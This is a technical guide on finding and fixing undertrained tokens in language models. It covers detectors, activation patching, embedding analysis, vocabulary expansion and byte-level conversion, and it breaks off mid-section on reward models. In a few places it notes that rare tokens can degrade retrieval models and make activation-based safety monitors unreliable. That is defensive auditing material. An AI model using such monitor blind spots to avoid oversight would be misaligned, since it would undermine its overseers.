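The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens, with rates from 67.4% in Llama-3.1-70B to 74.6% in Gemma-4-E4B. These rates are high, but without matching results for ordinary tokens, it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to the glitch tokens. The entity questions are the hardest to interpret, because a model may never have learned about an obscure product even if it reads the name correctly.

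Copying doesn't require such knowledge. When Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with smaller tokens that spell the same text, copying accuracy rose to 65.7%. Since the text was the same, the original tokens must have caused a good part of the copying errors.

The sentence test also catches faults that the isolated test misses. In Gemma-4-E4B, about 49% of glitch tokens fail simple repetition, but 67% of the sampled ones failed in a sentence. At least about 18% can therefore pass simple repetition and still fail in a sentence, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss every token that fails only on spelling or length.

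The damage seems to stay close to the token. In a separate test on three models, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens in sentences and asked about the other words. The models answered between 87% and 92% of these questions correctly.

### Rule out other causes

Before blaming an embedding, the auditor should try a few variations:

- Send the same text as smaller tokens, which is possible with any model that accepts token numbers directly. If the model still can't copy the text, the original token probably isn't the cause. This works less well for spelling and counting, because smaller pieces make those tasks easier even when the original token is well trained.
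- Run the same prompts on common tokens of similar length and in the same script. If 40% of nine-letter suspects fail the length task and 35% of common nine-letter words do too, the suspects are hardly unusual.
- Put the string in the middle of a complete request, in case the trouble comes from its position.
- Check the weights as well. A strange or offensive string in the vocabulary may have had too much training rather than too little, as *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) concludes about some clusters of tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

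A different fault can easily be mistaken for a glitch token. In one case, in late July 2026, people found that Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre replies to the message "see the below" followed by a dash. The replies included short stories, mathematics and what looked like other users' messages. Tang and colleagues cite a LessWrong post about this episode, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, as their glitch-token report for Opus 5.

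The post offers another explanation, that Claude took the message to be unfinished and continued it. A base model, which has had only pretraining, does this with any text. When people asked Claude about a strange reply, it consistently said the user had written the text. Asking to "see the math proof below" produced a proof, so the model was evidently reading the words correctly. An undertrained token would be more likely to garble them.

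The ending of the message strongly affected Claude's reply. A user on X noticed that a spaced-out divider produced replies that began mid-clause, as if Claude were finishing the user's sentence. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes a follow-up test that sent Claude punctuation 649 times. *What Claude Saw Below*, another account of the episode, notes that Markdown dividers and heading marks reliably produced such replies.

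These marks are extremely common in web text and code, so their embeddings have almost certainly had plenty of training. Claude's chat training may have contained few user messages ending in a divider, but that would be a gap in chat coverage rather than in the embedding table. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published the weights, and *What Claude Saw Below* found no public comment from the company.

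The simplest test would have been to ask Claude to copy the divider, then to answer an ordinary question with the divider in the middle. If Claude did both correctly, the token itself would be unlikely to be the cause.

### Test models without access to their weights

For a closed model, the best source of suspect tokens is open models that share its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo used such models to build a list for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For Claude 2, whose tokenizer Anthropic had released, they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "BFrontend" in "DVBFrontend".

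They then asked each model to reformat Python code containing a list of passwords, putting each one on its own line without changing it. The "passwords" were the suspect strings. Presenting them as passwords makes it harder for a model to treat a change as a helpful correction. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of the strings, and some could not tell their wrong copies from the originals. A few suspects caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to use a different tokenizer.

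Failures can be a clue to what a closed model was built from. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2, which is consistent with other evidence that Mistral derived the model from Llama 2 70B.

Simpler prompts can work too. Willison (2025) describes an exploration of DeepSeek V3 and R1 that told the models to repeat a string and nothing else. The models responded to " Nameeee" as if it were sometimes an emoji and sometimes a mathematical expression. The open-source tool garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, automates this kind of test with 100 suspect strings.

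A clean result from a tool like garak means little if the test strings aren't single tokens in the model's tokenizer. Many of the strings in garak's list, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", come from GPT-2's vocabulary. A newer tokenizer may split them into several ordinary tokens, which the model can copy easily. If the provider reports how many tokens each request uses, the auditor can check whether a string is a single token by adding it to a fixed prompt and seeing whether the total rises by one.

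*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that glitch tokens transfer across tokenizers and to commercial systems, and its researchers notified nine providers. But if another model's tokenizer splits the string differently, the original token can't be causing the failure there.

Many closed models also don't return probabilities, so the auditor has to repeat the prompt and count successes. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

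The product around the model can also change the result. Some people could reproduce the Opus 5 behaviour through Anthropic's API but not on its website, and by early August it had become hard to trigger at all. For each test, the auditor should record the date, exact model version, interface and settings, and should turn off any tools that would let the model copy a string by running code.

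## Looking inside the network for the effects of undertrained tokens

Prompts can show that a model mishandles a token, but rarely where the error starts. An auditor who has the weights can look for the source by recording activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for a given input. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. A bad input embedding can disturb both parts from the first layer onwards, while a bad output embedding does harm mainly when the model has to write the token.

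### Find where the fault enters

The most direct method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the result changes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used it to study how models assemble words from smaller tokens. The study took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and also gave the model each word in two pieces. Some splits worked well, such as "ad" and "vanced", after which the model predicted nearly the same next words as after the single token "advanced". But after "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

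Busigin and Pinter then paired good and bad splits that shared their second piece, such as "po" + "or", which works, and "err" + "or", which doesn't. On average, copying the second layer's attention output from the good run into the bad one moved the model 53% of the way towards representing the good run's word. When the pairs shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the feed-forward output moved the model 53% of the way. So attention passes on the identity of the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the second. In twelve models, most of this processing took place in the first 6% to 30% of layers.

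These were common words, not undertrained tokens, but an auditor can adapt the method:

1. Ask the same question twice, once with "fortawesome" as its own token and once with smaller tokens that spell it.
2. Check that the model answers correctly with the smaller tokens, and try another split if it doesn't.
3. Copy the hidden state at the last small token into the run that used the single token, replacing the state at that token's position. Repeat this at each layer.
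4. Note the layers at which the copy corrects the answer.

If a copy in the first third of the network works, the later layers can handle the word, so the input embedding is probably at fault. Copies in the last few layers usually won't help, because later positions have already used the bad vector. If the model answers questions about the word correctly but still can't write it, the output embedding is a more likely cause.

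### How far the disturbance spreads

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared activations for tokens that Llama-2-7b-chat could and couldn't repeat. Of its 32,000 tokens, 6,425 failed a single repetition prompt. The attention weights and feed-forward activations for these tokens differed from those for an equal number of randomly chosen tokens that passed. The differences were greatest in roughly the last third of the network. The researchers took this as a sign that a small early error grows as it passes through the layers.

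The comparison doesn't show this, though it is plausible. The late layers prepare the model's answer, so their activations would differ whenever the model was about to give a wrong answer, whatever the cause. The two groups also weren't matched for script or length, so some of the difference may come from comparing English words with foreign fragments.

Text embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector so that search software can compare passages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found 868 "sticky" tokens in 40 such models. Inserting one repeatedly pulls the similarity between two sentences towards a fixed value, whatever the sentences mean. In one model, the token "lucrarea" pulled it to about 0.8, the average similarity between the model's token embeddings. Inserting sticky tokens cut search accuracy by more than half in some models, and an analysis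 of attention suggested that these tokens outweighed the rest of the text.

Many sticky tokens were unused entries or fragments of foreign words, but the list also includes "hello", "carpet" and "human", so stickiness isn't a reliable sign of undertraining. The damage may also be specific to models that combine a whole passage into one vector, because a chat model keeps a separate vector for each position.

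### Train a classifier on the activations

GlitchProber turns these differences into a detector:

1. It draws a random 10% of the vocabulary, asks the model to repeat each token, and labels the token by whether the model succeeds.
2. It records the attention weights and two sets of feed-forward activations in selected layers while the model reads each prompt.
3. It compresses these to 75 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
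4. It trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for a boundary between the two groups.
5. It applies the classifier to the rest of the vocabulary, then repeats the prompt test on every token the classifier flags and keeps only those that fail.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues report an average F1 score of 0.86 on five models. F1 combines precision, the share of reported tokens that are truly bad, with recall, the share of bad tokens that the detector reports:

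F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The 0.86 figure matches the result of their experiment on the detector's components. Their main comparison with other detectors gives a lower average of 0.78, with a recall of 64%, and they don't explain the difference. Precision is 100% in both because the detector's last step repeats the test that defines a bad token.

The scores without that final check better measure what the activations contribute. The check can only remove false alarms, so the two F1 scores are enough to calculate how many of the classifier's flags were correct.

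| Model | F1 with final check | F1 without it | Correct flags before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.85 | 0.61 | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 42% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.89 | 0.55 | 42% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 0.87 | 0.45 | 32% |
| Gemma-2b-it | 0.81 | 0.42 | 31% |

About 20% of Llama 2's tokens and 11% of Gemma's failed the prompt test, so flagged tokens were roughly two and a half to three times as likely to fail as tokens overall. That makes the flag useful but far from conclusive. Labelling 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary instead of 10% raised recall only from 69% to 78%, so some failing tokens probably look normal in these activations.

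The detector took an average of 89 minutes per model on a workstation with two A100 GPUs, and used 83 to 131 GB of memory. Without the compression step, it ran out of memory at 250 GB. Testing every token took about 27 hours, but that baseline also included spelling and length tasks, so the detector saves less time than the difference between these figures. An auditor with about a day of computing time can test the whole vocabulary and catch the third of the failures that the detector misses.

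GlitchProber also can't find faults that prompts miss, since every token it reports has failed a prompt. Zhang, Bai and colleagues didn't compare it with ranking tokens by the length of their embeddings, which takes much less computation. Wu and colleagues left it out of their later comparison because it needs labelled examples and their other detectors don't. So there is no direct evidence that recording activations works better than the simpler methods.

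### Look for clusters in the embedding table

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* introduced an earlier detector, GlitchHunter, based on the observation that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight

exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where d is the distance between the two embeddings, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts for how crowded that part of the table is. An algorithm called Leiden then divides the network of links into clusters. GlitchHunter tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster with prompts, discards clusters where none fail, and rebuilds the links among the remaining tokens. It repeats this until no more clusters drop out.

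The paper's figure of 182,517 tokens is the combined size of the three vocabularies in its survey of glitch tokens. GlitchHunter was tested on eight open models, with an average precision of 99.4% and recall of 63.2%. Based on the individual times, it took about 83 minutes per model, compared with 365 minutes for testing every token. It is unclear how it achieved such high precision, because the published procedure doesn't test every token in the clusters it keeps.

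GlitchHunter can miss bad tokens because it tests only a sample from each cluster. If 10 of a cluster's 200 tokens are bad, a sample of 10 has a 59% chance of containing none of them, in which case GlitchHunter discards the whole cluster. The method therefore works best when bad tokens are packed together, as unused rows often are, and worst when they are scattered among healthy ones.

Later results are much less favourable to GlitchHunter. Wu and colleagues counted the failing tokens among each detector's first 2,000 candidates. On average across ten models, GlitchHunter found 83, Land and Bartolo's ranking found 886, and GlitchMiner found 980. The test puts GlitchHunter at a disadvantage, because it needs to sample more than 6,000 tokens in its first round on a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's. But an auditor who can test only a small number of tokens faces the same limit.

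Different definitions of failure also affect these scores. In Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchHunter found 65% of about 2,300 glitch tokens in its own paper, but 30% of 6,425 in Zhang, Bai and colleagues' comparison. The original survey found that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, about a third of the combined list. Both versions were trained on the same data, so rarity alone can't account for most of that list.

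### Decompose the output table

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, published in May 2026, looks for structure in the output embeddings without running the model. Its method, singular value decomposition, writes the table W as

W = U S Vᵀ.

Each column of V is a direction in which the hidden state can point. The matching column of U gives every token a score for that direction, and the matching entry in S, the singular value, gives the direction's strength. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the model is most likely to predict when its hidden state points that way. In gpt-oss-120b, the top tokens for the strongest direction are punctuation and common English words. In Gemma-2-2B, they are old spellings with a long s, such as "itſelf".

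The paper attributes strong clusters like these to text that was heavily represented in training. It treats undertrained tokens as the opposite problem and looks for them with a separate score,

WPS(t) = Σ Sₖ |Uₜₖ|.

Tokens more than two standard deviations below the average are suspected of being undertrained. This rule flags 4.9% of the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

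An auditor's choice of fix should depend on how often a spam phrase appeared in the training data. If the phrase was rare, the model may misinterpret it, and adding training examples or splitting the phrase into smaller tokens could help. If it appeared millions of times, the model may interpret it correctly but generate it too often, and more examples would make the problem worse.

However, a strong cluster can also come from unused tokens, because their output rows drift in a common direction and enough of them can produce a large singular value. For example, 5,000 identical rows of length 1 give a singular value of √5,000, or about 71, while the second-largest value in Qwen2.5-1.5B is only 23. Gemma's long-s words could therefore be common in its training data, as the paper concludes, or they could be left over from the tokenizer's sample, with output rows that drifted together. Token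 counts from the training data would settle the question, and repetition prompts would help.

The undertraining score adds up the absolute values of Sₖ Uₜₖ, which are the coordinates of token t's output row after a rotation. A row with rotated coordinates 3 and −4 scores 7, while its ordinary length is 5. The score therefore roughly measures row length, and an auditor would probably get a similar ranking without the decomposition. Like any check on output length, it can miss tokens whose input rows are near zero.

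Even so, checking the output side can find tokens that the input side misses. Chinese lottery phrases in gpt-oss have some of the model's longest input rows, but a dense group of them scores about 0.87 on the output side, close to the reserved tokens at 0.63 and far below the average of 9.95. The paper hasn't tested its list of suspects against labelled glitch tokens, and many of the suspects may be harmless. Gemma's lowest scores mostly belong to single characters, control codes and redundant entries.

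### Read the model's predictions layer by layer

A method called the logit lens applies the output table to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there:

logits at layer ℓ = W hₗ.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The token "C" might enter the top 20 predictions at layer 6 and reach first place at the last layer. An auditor could track a suspect token's rank across layers on a similar repetition prompt, to see whether the model starts to predict the token and then stops.

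This method has two general problems. Intermediate layers may not store information in the form that the output table requires, and the method shows only what is present at a layer, not what causes the final answer. Undertrained tokens add a third problem, because the method scores each token using its own output row. If that row is poorly trained, the token will score badly at every layer, even if the network has processed it correctly.

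Rare tokens can also appear in these readings as an artifact of the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the logit lens's top predictions in early layers, probably because that group contains tens of thousands of tokens. With the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, frequent tokens dominated instead. An auditor who sees strange tokens in an early layer should therefore first suspect that the lens produced them.

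### Sparse autoencoders can be undertrained too

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active "features", many of which people can interpret. Its reconstruction error is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A high error on a token may come from gaps in the autoencoder's own training data rather than from a poorly trained part of the model.

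*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) tested this on public autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Error was steadily lower for tokens that were more frequent in OpenWebText. Dooms and Wilhelm estimated that between 35% and 45% of the features mostly reconstructed common single tokens, which suggests that the autoencoders had in effect memorised those tokens.

GPT-2 can't show whether the model or the autoencoder is responsible, because OpenWebText imitates GPT-2's own training data, and a token that is rare for one is usually rare for the other. To separate them, an auditor could choose tokens whose frequencies differ between the two datasets. If the autoencoder's data matter most, the errors should look like this:

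| | Common in the autoencoder's data | Rare in the autoencoder's data |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained in the model | Low error | High error |
| Undertrained in the model | Low error | High error |

The bottom-left cell matters most. A bad embedding produces activations as repeatable as a good one's, so an autoencoder that sees enough of them should learn to reconstruct them, and the low reconstruction error would hide the fault.

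Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy provides some evidence that the autoencoder causes much of the error. They gave it a table with one learned vector per token, which supplies a starting guess for the activation. Replacing Pythia 1.4B's real activations with the autoencoder's output then increased the model's loss by 0.045 instead of 0.076 at layer 12, and by 0.121 instead of 0.155 at layer 20. The language model hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from the autoencoder. But training updates each row of the table only when its token occurs, so rare tokens can be undertrained there as well.

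Another check is to compare autoencoders of different sizes. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the autoencoder's error on each token into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activation and a remainder. Wider autoencoders reduced the predictable part but left the remainder mostly unchanged. Error that shrinks with width is due to the autoencoder, but the rest could come from either the autoencoder or the network.

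A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly from features that aren't real. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction, v, and differ only in size. An autoencoder could rebuild them from v alone, or from two features, 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is any direction at right angles to v. The two features add up to v exactly, although u never occurs in the activations. Undertrained tokens may come close to this case because their embeddings are often nearly identical. If an auditor switches off a "glitch feature", the change in behaviour may come partly from an error that the autoencoder introduced.

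### When the extra cost is worth paying

Ranking all the tokens in a vocabulary by their weights and testing the suspects with prompts takes less compute than recording activations for every token, and there is no good evidence that it finds fewer undertrained tokens.

Patching is worthwhile for a few important tokens, such as a drug name that a hospital's software depends on and the model misreads, when the right repair depends on the cause. Testing one prompt at every layer of a 32-layer model takes only about 34 runs, so most of the effort is an engineer's time. Patching also helps when a token fails prompt tests but its weights look normal, as with the long input rows in gpt-oss.

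Developers who monitor a deployed model with a sparse autoencoder or an activation classifier have another reason to test rare tokens. If the monitor's training data lacked those tokens, its readings may be unreliable even when the language model handles them well.

It is still unclear whether activations can reveal undertraining that the weights don't, but researchers could test this using OLMo's public token counts. They could train GlitchProber's classifier to predict which tokens were rare in OLMo's training data, instead of which ones fail a prompt, and compare its predictions with those based on embedding length, using tokens the classifier wasn't trained on.

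## Adding tokens or changing the tokenizer of an existing model

People who adapt a finished model often edit its vocabulary, which can leave it with embedding rows that were not trained during pretraining. They may use spare tokens as chat markers, add words for a language or a specialist field, or replace the tokenizer. They then have to choose starting values for the untrained rows, train them, and check that the training worked.

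### Spare tokens and chat markers

Developers often reserve vocabulary entries so that users can add control tokens later without resizing the embedding tables. Land and Bartolo found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba, where the start-of-text marker was the only special token that had been trained. Anyone who uses two of these untrained tokens to mark the user's and assistant's turns starts with embeddings that carry no learned meaning.

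OpenAI avoided a late change of this kind in gpt-oss by using one tokenizer, including the chat-format tokens, in every stage of training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). But a model learns a token only from text that contains it, and the reserved tokens in gpt-oss still have the short rows described earlier.

A sensible starting value for a marker is the average of the rows for existing tokens with a related meaning. An end-of-turn marker could start from the average of " end", " of" and " turn", or from the row for the existing end-of-text marker. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) explains that averaging similar tokens gives a new row roughly the length and direction typical of the model's existing rows.

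Chat markers get plenty of data, since 10,000 conversations with four replies in each provide 40,000 end-of-turn markers. However, developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's words. If they also leave out the marker that ends each reply, the model never learns to write it and may not stop. To check, the auditor can generate a few hundred replies and count how many end with the marker instead of running to the length limit.

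### Adapters can leave new rows frozen

Many people fine-tune a model with small adapters because training every parameter takes too much memory. The most common kind, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it,

W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The usual setup corrects the attention and feed-forward layers but not the embedding tables. A new token then keeps its starting row, however many training examples contain it.

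The 478 reserved tokens in MiniCPM5-2B have all-zero input rows and share a single output row. If a developer used two of them as turn markers and froze the input and output tables, the model would receive the same vector for both and could tell them apart only from the surrounding text. It would also give all 478 tokens the same probability in every context. That probability could be at most 1/478, or about 0.2%, so the model would almost never end its turn.

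The problem is less severe when the frozen rows differ, because adapters can learn to treat an arbitrary but distinctive input vector as a signal. Generating the token is harder if its output row is close to those of other unused tokens. To make one token 100 times as likely as another, the model needs a score difference of ln 100, or about 4.6. If their output rows are only 0.01 apart, the hidden state needs a component of about 460 along the difference between them.

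The remedy is to train the new rows along with the adapters. The rest of the table can stay frozen. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of Qwen3.8-27B's two tables has about 1.27 billion entries, in rows of 5,120. Ten new tokens have only 102,400 entries across both tables.

The auditor can use the checkpoint comparison described earlier to check whether the rows were frozen. The comparison should preferably use the files that will be released, because a developer can train the rows correctly and then save only the adapter.

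### Starting values for new words

With added tokens, a model can encode text in far fewer tokens in languages that its original tokenizer handled badly. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Only 1,569 of the 131,072 tokens in its original vocabulary contained Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The new tokens reduced the average number of tokens per Hindi word from 1.95 to 1.25.

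There are several ways to fill the new tokens' rows in the embedding tables.

| Starting value | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw small random numbers | Slow to train, and can distort predictions |
| Overall mean | Average the whole table and add a little noise | New tokens start out almost identical |
| Average of old pieces | Average the tokens that used to spell the word | Ignores their order |
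| Average of similar tokens | Find similar tokens with another model's word vectors | Depends on how well the other model fits |
| Learned | Adjust the row until the model predicts well or behaves as it did with the old pieces | Needs extra training and suitable text |

A bad output row can do harm before the model has seen the new word. Suppose the model's scores for ordinary tokens run from −30 to −5. A new token whose output row is all zeros always scores 0, which makes it about 148 times as likely as the highest-scoring ordinary token.

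The overall mean avoids this. Ignoring the noise, a new token's score is then the average of the old scores, s̄. For n old tokens with scores sᵢ,

Σ exp(sᵢ) ≥ n exp(s̄),

so m new tokens can take at most m/(n + m) of the total probability. For the Hindi extension the limit is 16%, and the real figure should be much lower because scores vary widely. The overall mean is the default in Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used software library. Its drawback is that, as *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) points out, only later training can make the new tokens different from each other.

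Averaging the old pieces gives each word a more informative start. Suppose a tokenizer splits "fortawesome" into "fort", with the row (2, −1, 2), and "awesome", with the row (2, 2, −1). Both rows have length 3. Their average is

½ [(2, −1, 2) + (2, 2, −1)] = (2, 0.5, 0.5),

which has length 2.12. Averaging shortens a row whenever the pieces point in different directions. Two common adjustments are to rescale the average to a normal length and to give longer pieces more weight.

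| Starting value for "fortawesome" | Row | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.12 |
| Plain average, rescaled | (2.83, 0.71, 0.71) | 3 |
| Weighted by number of letters (4 and 7) | (2, 0.91, 0.09) | 2.20 |

A plain average of the old tokens' rows ignores their order, so "housework" and "workhouse" would start with the same row if both split into "house" and "work". The average also inherits any faults in those rows. If a new token combined "awesome" and "fort", and the row for "fort" were close to zero, the new row would start as little more than half the row for "awesome". The developer should therefore check the old tokens for undertraining before averaging their rows.

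Joshi and colleagues compared more than 20 starting values for new tokens. Averages of old pieces did better than both the overall mean and the methods based on other models. The best combination used plain averages rescaled to suit Hindi for the input rows, and averages weighted by number of characters for the output rows. This combination matched the overall mean's validation loss in less than a sixth of the training steps, and it scored higher on a Hindi test after 500 steps than the overall mean did after 3,500.

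The comparison covers one language and one model, but it is well established that random values perform poorly. *Token Distillation* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which they did worse than more informed choices. It also describes training the new rows directly to improve the model's predictions on text that contains the new words.

### How much training the new rows need

The loss at the start of training is a poor guide to which starting values will work best. Joshi and colleagues found that the ranking could change after a little training, but that a 50-step trial, or about 420 million tokens, was reliable. At the same number of tokens per step, their 500-step result took about 4.2 billion tokens.

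Liquid AI used far more data when it nearly doubled the vocabulary of LFM2-8B-A1B, a model with tied embeddings. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes copying 63,151 embedding rows unchanged and filling another 61,866 with averages of old token embeddings. Before any further training, the change lowered the model's aggregate benchmark score by 5.8 points.

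They then trained only the new rows, on 600 billion tokens, which recovered 4.8 of those points. They closed the rest of the gap by training every parameter on another 400 billion tokens. Training every parameter from the start had damaged parts of the model that already worked, and even the copied rows got worse if they were trained while the main network was frozen.

*Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (2025) used the simpler method of training all parameters at once after adding e-commerce terms. It trained on the same kind of data that had already been used to adapt the model to e-commerce, so the main network had less to adjust to. Training all parameters at once is riskier when the new text is mostly in languages the model barely knows.

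The choice of benchmark also matters, because an auditor who runs only multiple-choice tests can miss problems with text generation. When Smith and colleagues used mostly English text in the second stage, multiple-choice scores held up but the model got worse at a broad range of tasks that required it to generate text. A more multilingual mixture fixed this.

Average loss per token is misleading too, because the new tokens are longer. Suppose a model averages a loss of 2.0 per token with the old Hindi tokenizer, which uses 1.95 tokens per word, and 3.0 with the new one, which uses 1.25. The loss per word has fallen from 3.90 to 3.75, even though the loss per token has risen. The auditor should compare loss per byte of the same text, after checking that neither tokenizer drops any characters.

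Indicators computed from the weights also become less useful, because a row initialized as an average has a fairly normal length and a sensible direction before any training. The developer should save the starting rows so that the auditor can measure how far each one moved, and should count how often each new token occurs in the added training data.

### Check tokens added by hand

Rakuten 7B adapts Mistral 7B to Japanese through continued pretraining with a vocabulary enlarged from 32,000 entries to 48,000. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 undertrained tokens among the 957 they tested (6.9%), compared with 53 of 637 (8.3%) in a later version of Mistral 7B. The added entries accounted for about their proportional share of the undertrained tokens, so the extra training seems to have worked for most additions. One exception was "稲田大学", a leftover piece of "早稲田大学" (Waseda University).

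Cohere's Command R had a different problem. Its developers added by hand the roughly 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens mentioned earlier, more than four times as many as the tokens in the same model that failed Land and Bartolo's prompt test. Re-encoding the vocabulary before training would have exposed them.

Correcting the tokenizer after training could make the model handle these emoji worse. The tokenizer now splits each emoji into smaller tokens, which the model may handle well. If a software update made the dedicated emoji tokens reachable, the same messages would contain untrained tokens. The developer should either leave those tokens unreachable or train them first.

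A token added by hand can also break up ordinary words. By default, Hugging Face's software looks for added tokens before it applies the usual merges, even in the middle of a word. If a pharmacy adds the drug name "Alli", the name "Allison" becomes "Alli" and "son". The auditor can catch this by tokenizing a large sample of real text with both the old and new tokenizers and reviewing every word that splits differently.

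### Replacing the whole tokenizer

When a developer adopts an unrelated tokenizer, some of its tokens will exactly match old ones and can keep their rows. This also preserves old faults, such as the undertrained row of a Reddit username that is in both vocabularies. Each remaining token needs a starting value, either the average of the rows for its old pieces or one of the other options, and the model then needs further training to adapt to the new way of splitting text.

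Some tools transplant tokens from a donor model without training. They express each token as a combination of tokens that both models share, then build the same combination from the recipient's rows. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a row harmless in the donor can become active in the recipient, so an auditor needs to test both models.

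When the developer does train the model, the source of the text can matter as much as the amount. In a pilot experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model with a new vocabulary learned to imitate the original. When they also trained it on prompts written by other people, its loss per byte rose by 26% on code and 16% on English. These increases disappeared when they trained it only on the original model's replies.

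### Converting a model to read bytes

The most drastic change is to drop the large vocabulary and have the model read the bytes that computers use to store text. In October 2026, *Nature* published a method for converting existing models this way. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the method needs less than 1% of the usual training and largely preserves the original model's performance.

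*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, explains how it works. A small network reads the bytes and groups them into patches about the size of the old tokens. The original main network processes the patches, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. The team first trained the new parts on 9.8 billion tokens of text with the main network frozen, then trained everything on 39.3 billion.

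In the first stage, the new parts learned to imitate the old embeddings. Matching the vectors that the main network's first four layers produced from the old embeddings worked much better than matching the embeddings directly. The same approach could help developers learn embeddings for ordinary new tokens.

A byte model has no unreachable emoji and no output rows for usernames or leftover fragments. Ai2, the research institute that led the preprint, also expects byte models to handle spelling, unusual text and languages other than English better. The preprint says they can also avoid the odd behaviour of ordinary models when a prompt ends mid-word.

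何 (2026) reported on a Taiwanese news site, in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, that the team converted versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 with up to about 8 billion parameters. The converted Olmo 3 scored 78.1 on character-level tasks, compared with 54.3 for the original. Some of the gain probably came from 75 million tokens of spelling exercises in the training data, though in the preprint the converted model still scored higher than an original trained on the same mixture.

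In the preprint, the converted model's scores fell in other areas, from 55.3 to 48.9 in mathematics and from 49.0 to 40.6 for solving one set of programming problems at the first attempt. The team attributes most of the overall gap to the continued training rather than the switch to bytes.

The preprint's design also keeps the old input embeddings. At each byte, the model looks up the longest old token that ends there and adds its embedding to the byte's own. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, the model looks up "kar" at the "r" in "karp", though the old tokenizer rarely produced that fragment. Such fragments now get trained whenever the longer word occurs. But a username missing from the conversion data still has its old, undertrained embedding, so an auditor should keep testing the old list of suspect tokens. Minixhofer and colleagues note that a larger byte-reading network could replace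 this lookup.

Zhang and colleagues removed the tokenizer from Qwen3.8-27B, cutting the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 without grouping bytes into patches. They needed no new embedding rows because the old vocabulary already included every byte. But those rows were poorly prepared for Chinese, because the original model had never received 99.4% of Chinese characters as single bytes.

After the first stage of training, the converted model got 29 of 30 general test questions right but could not translate any of 12 English terms into Chinese. It got 11 or 12 right in tests with English answers, so it still had the knowledge but had lost the link to the written Chinese words. A second stage, mostly on Wikipedia text, raised the Chinese translation score to 12 out of 12.

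The finished model matched the original on four of the seven benchmarks run without step-by-step reasoning, and improved from 75.2 to 84.0 on an English test of character skills. It produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the original speed. It got worse at recalling how Chinese characters are pronounced and how many strokes they have, and step-by-step reasoning didn't help. This may be because the original model had stored some of these facts in the rows for whole characters, which the conversion deleted.

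## Auditing a reward model where its preference data are thin

A reward model reads text through its backbone's input embeddings, so it inherits any undertrained tokens the backbone has. It also learns only from pairs of responses that people have judged, and those people may never have compared some kinds of response with each other, a gap that token counts can't reveal.

### Responses that nobody compared

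The usual training loss for a pair of responses to the same prompt is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where r is the model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the difference between scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. The loss depends only on differences, so the data can fix the scores only up to a constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain.

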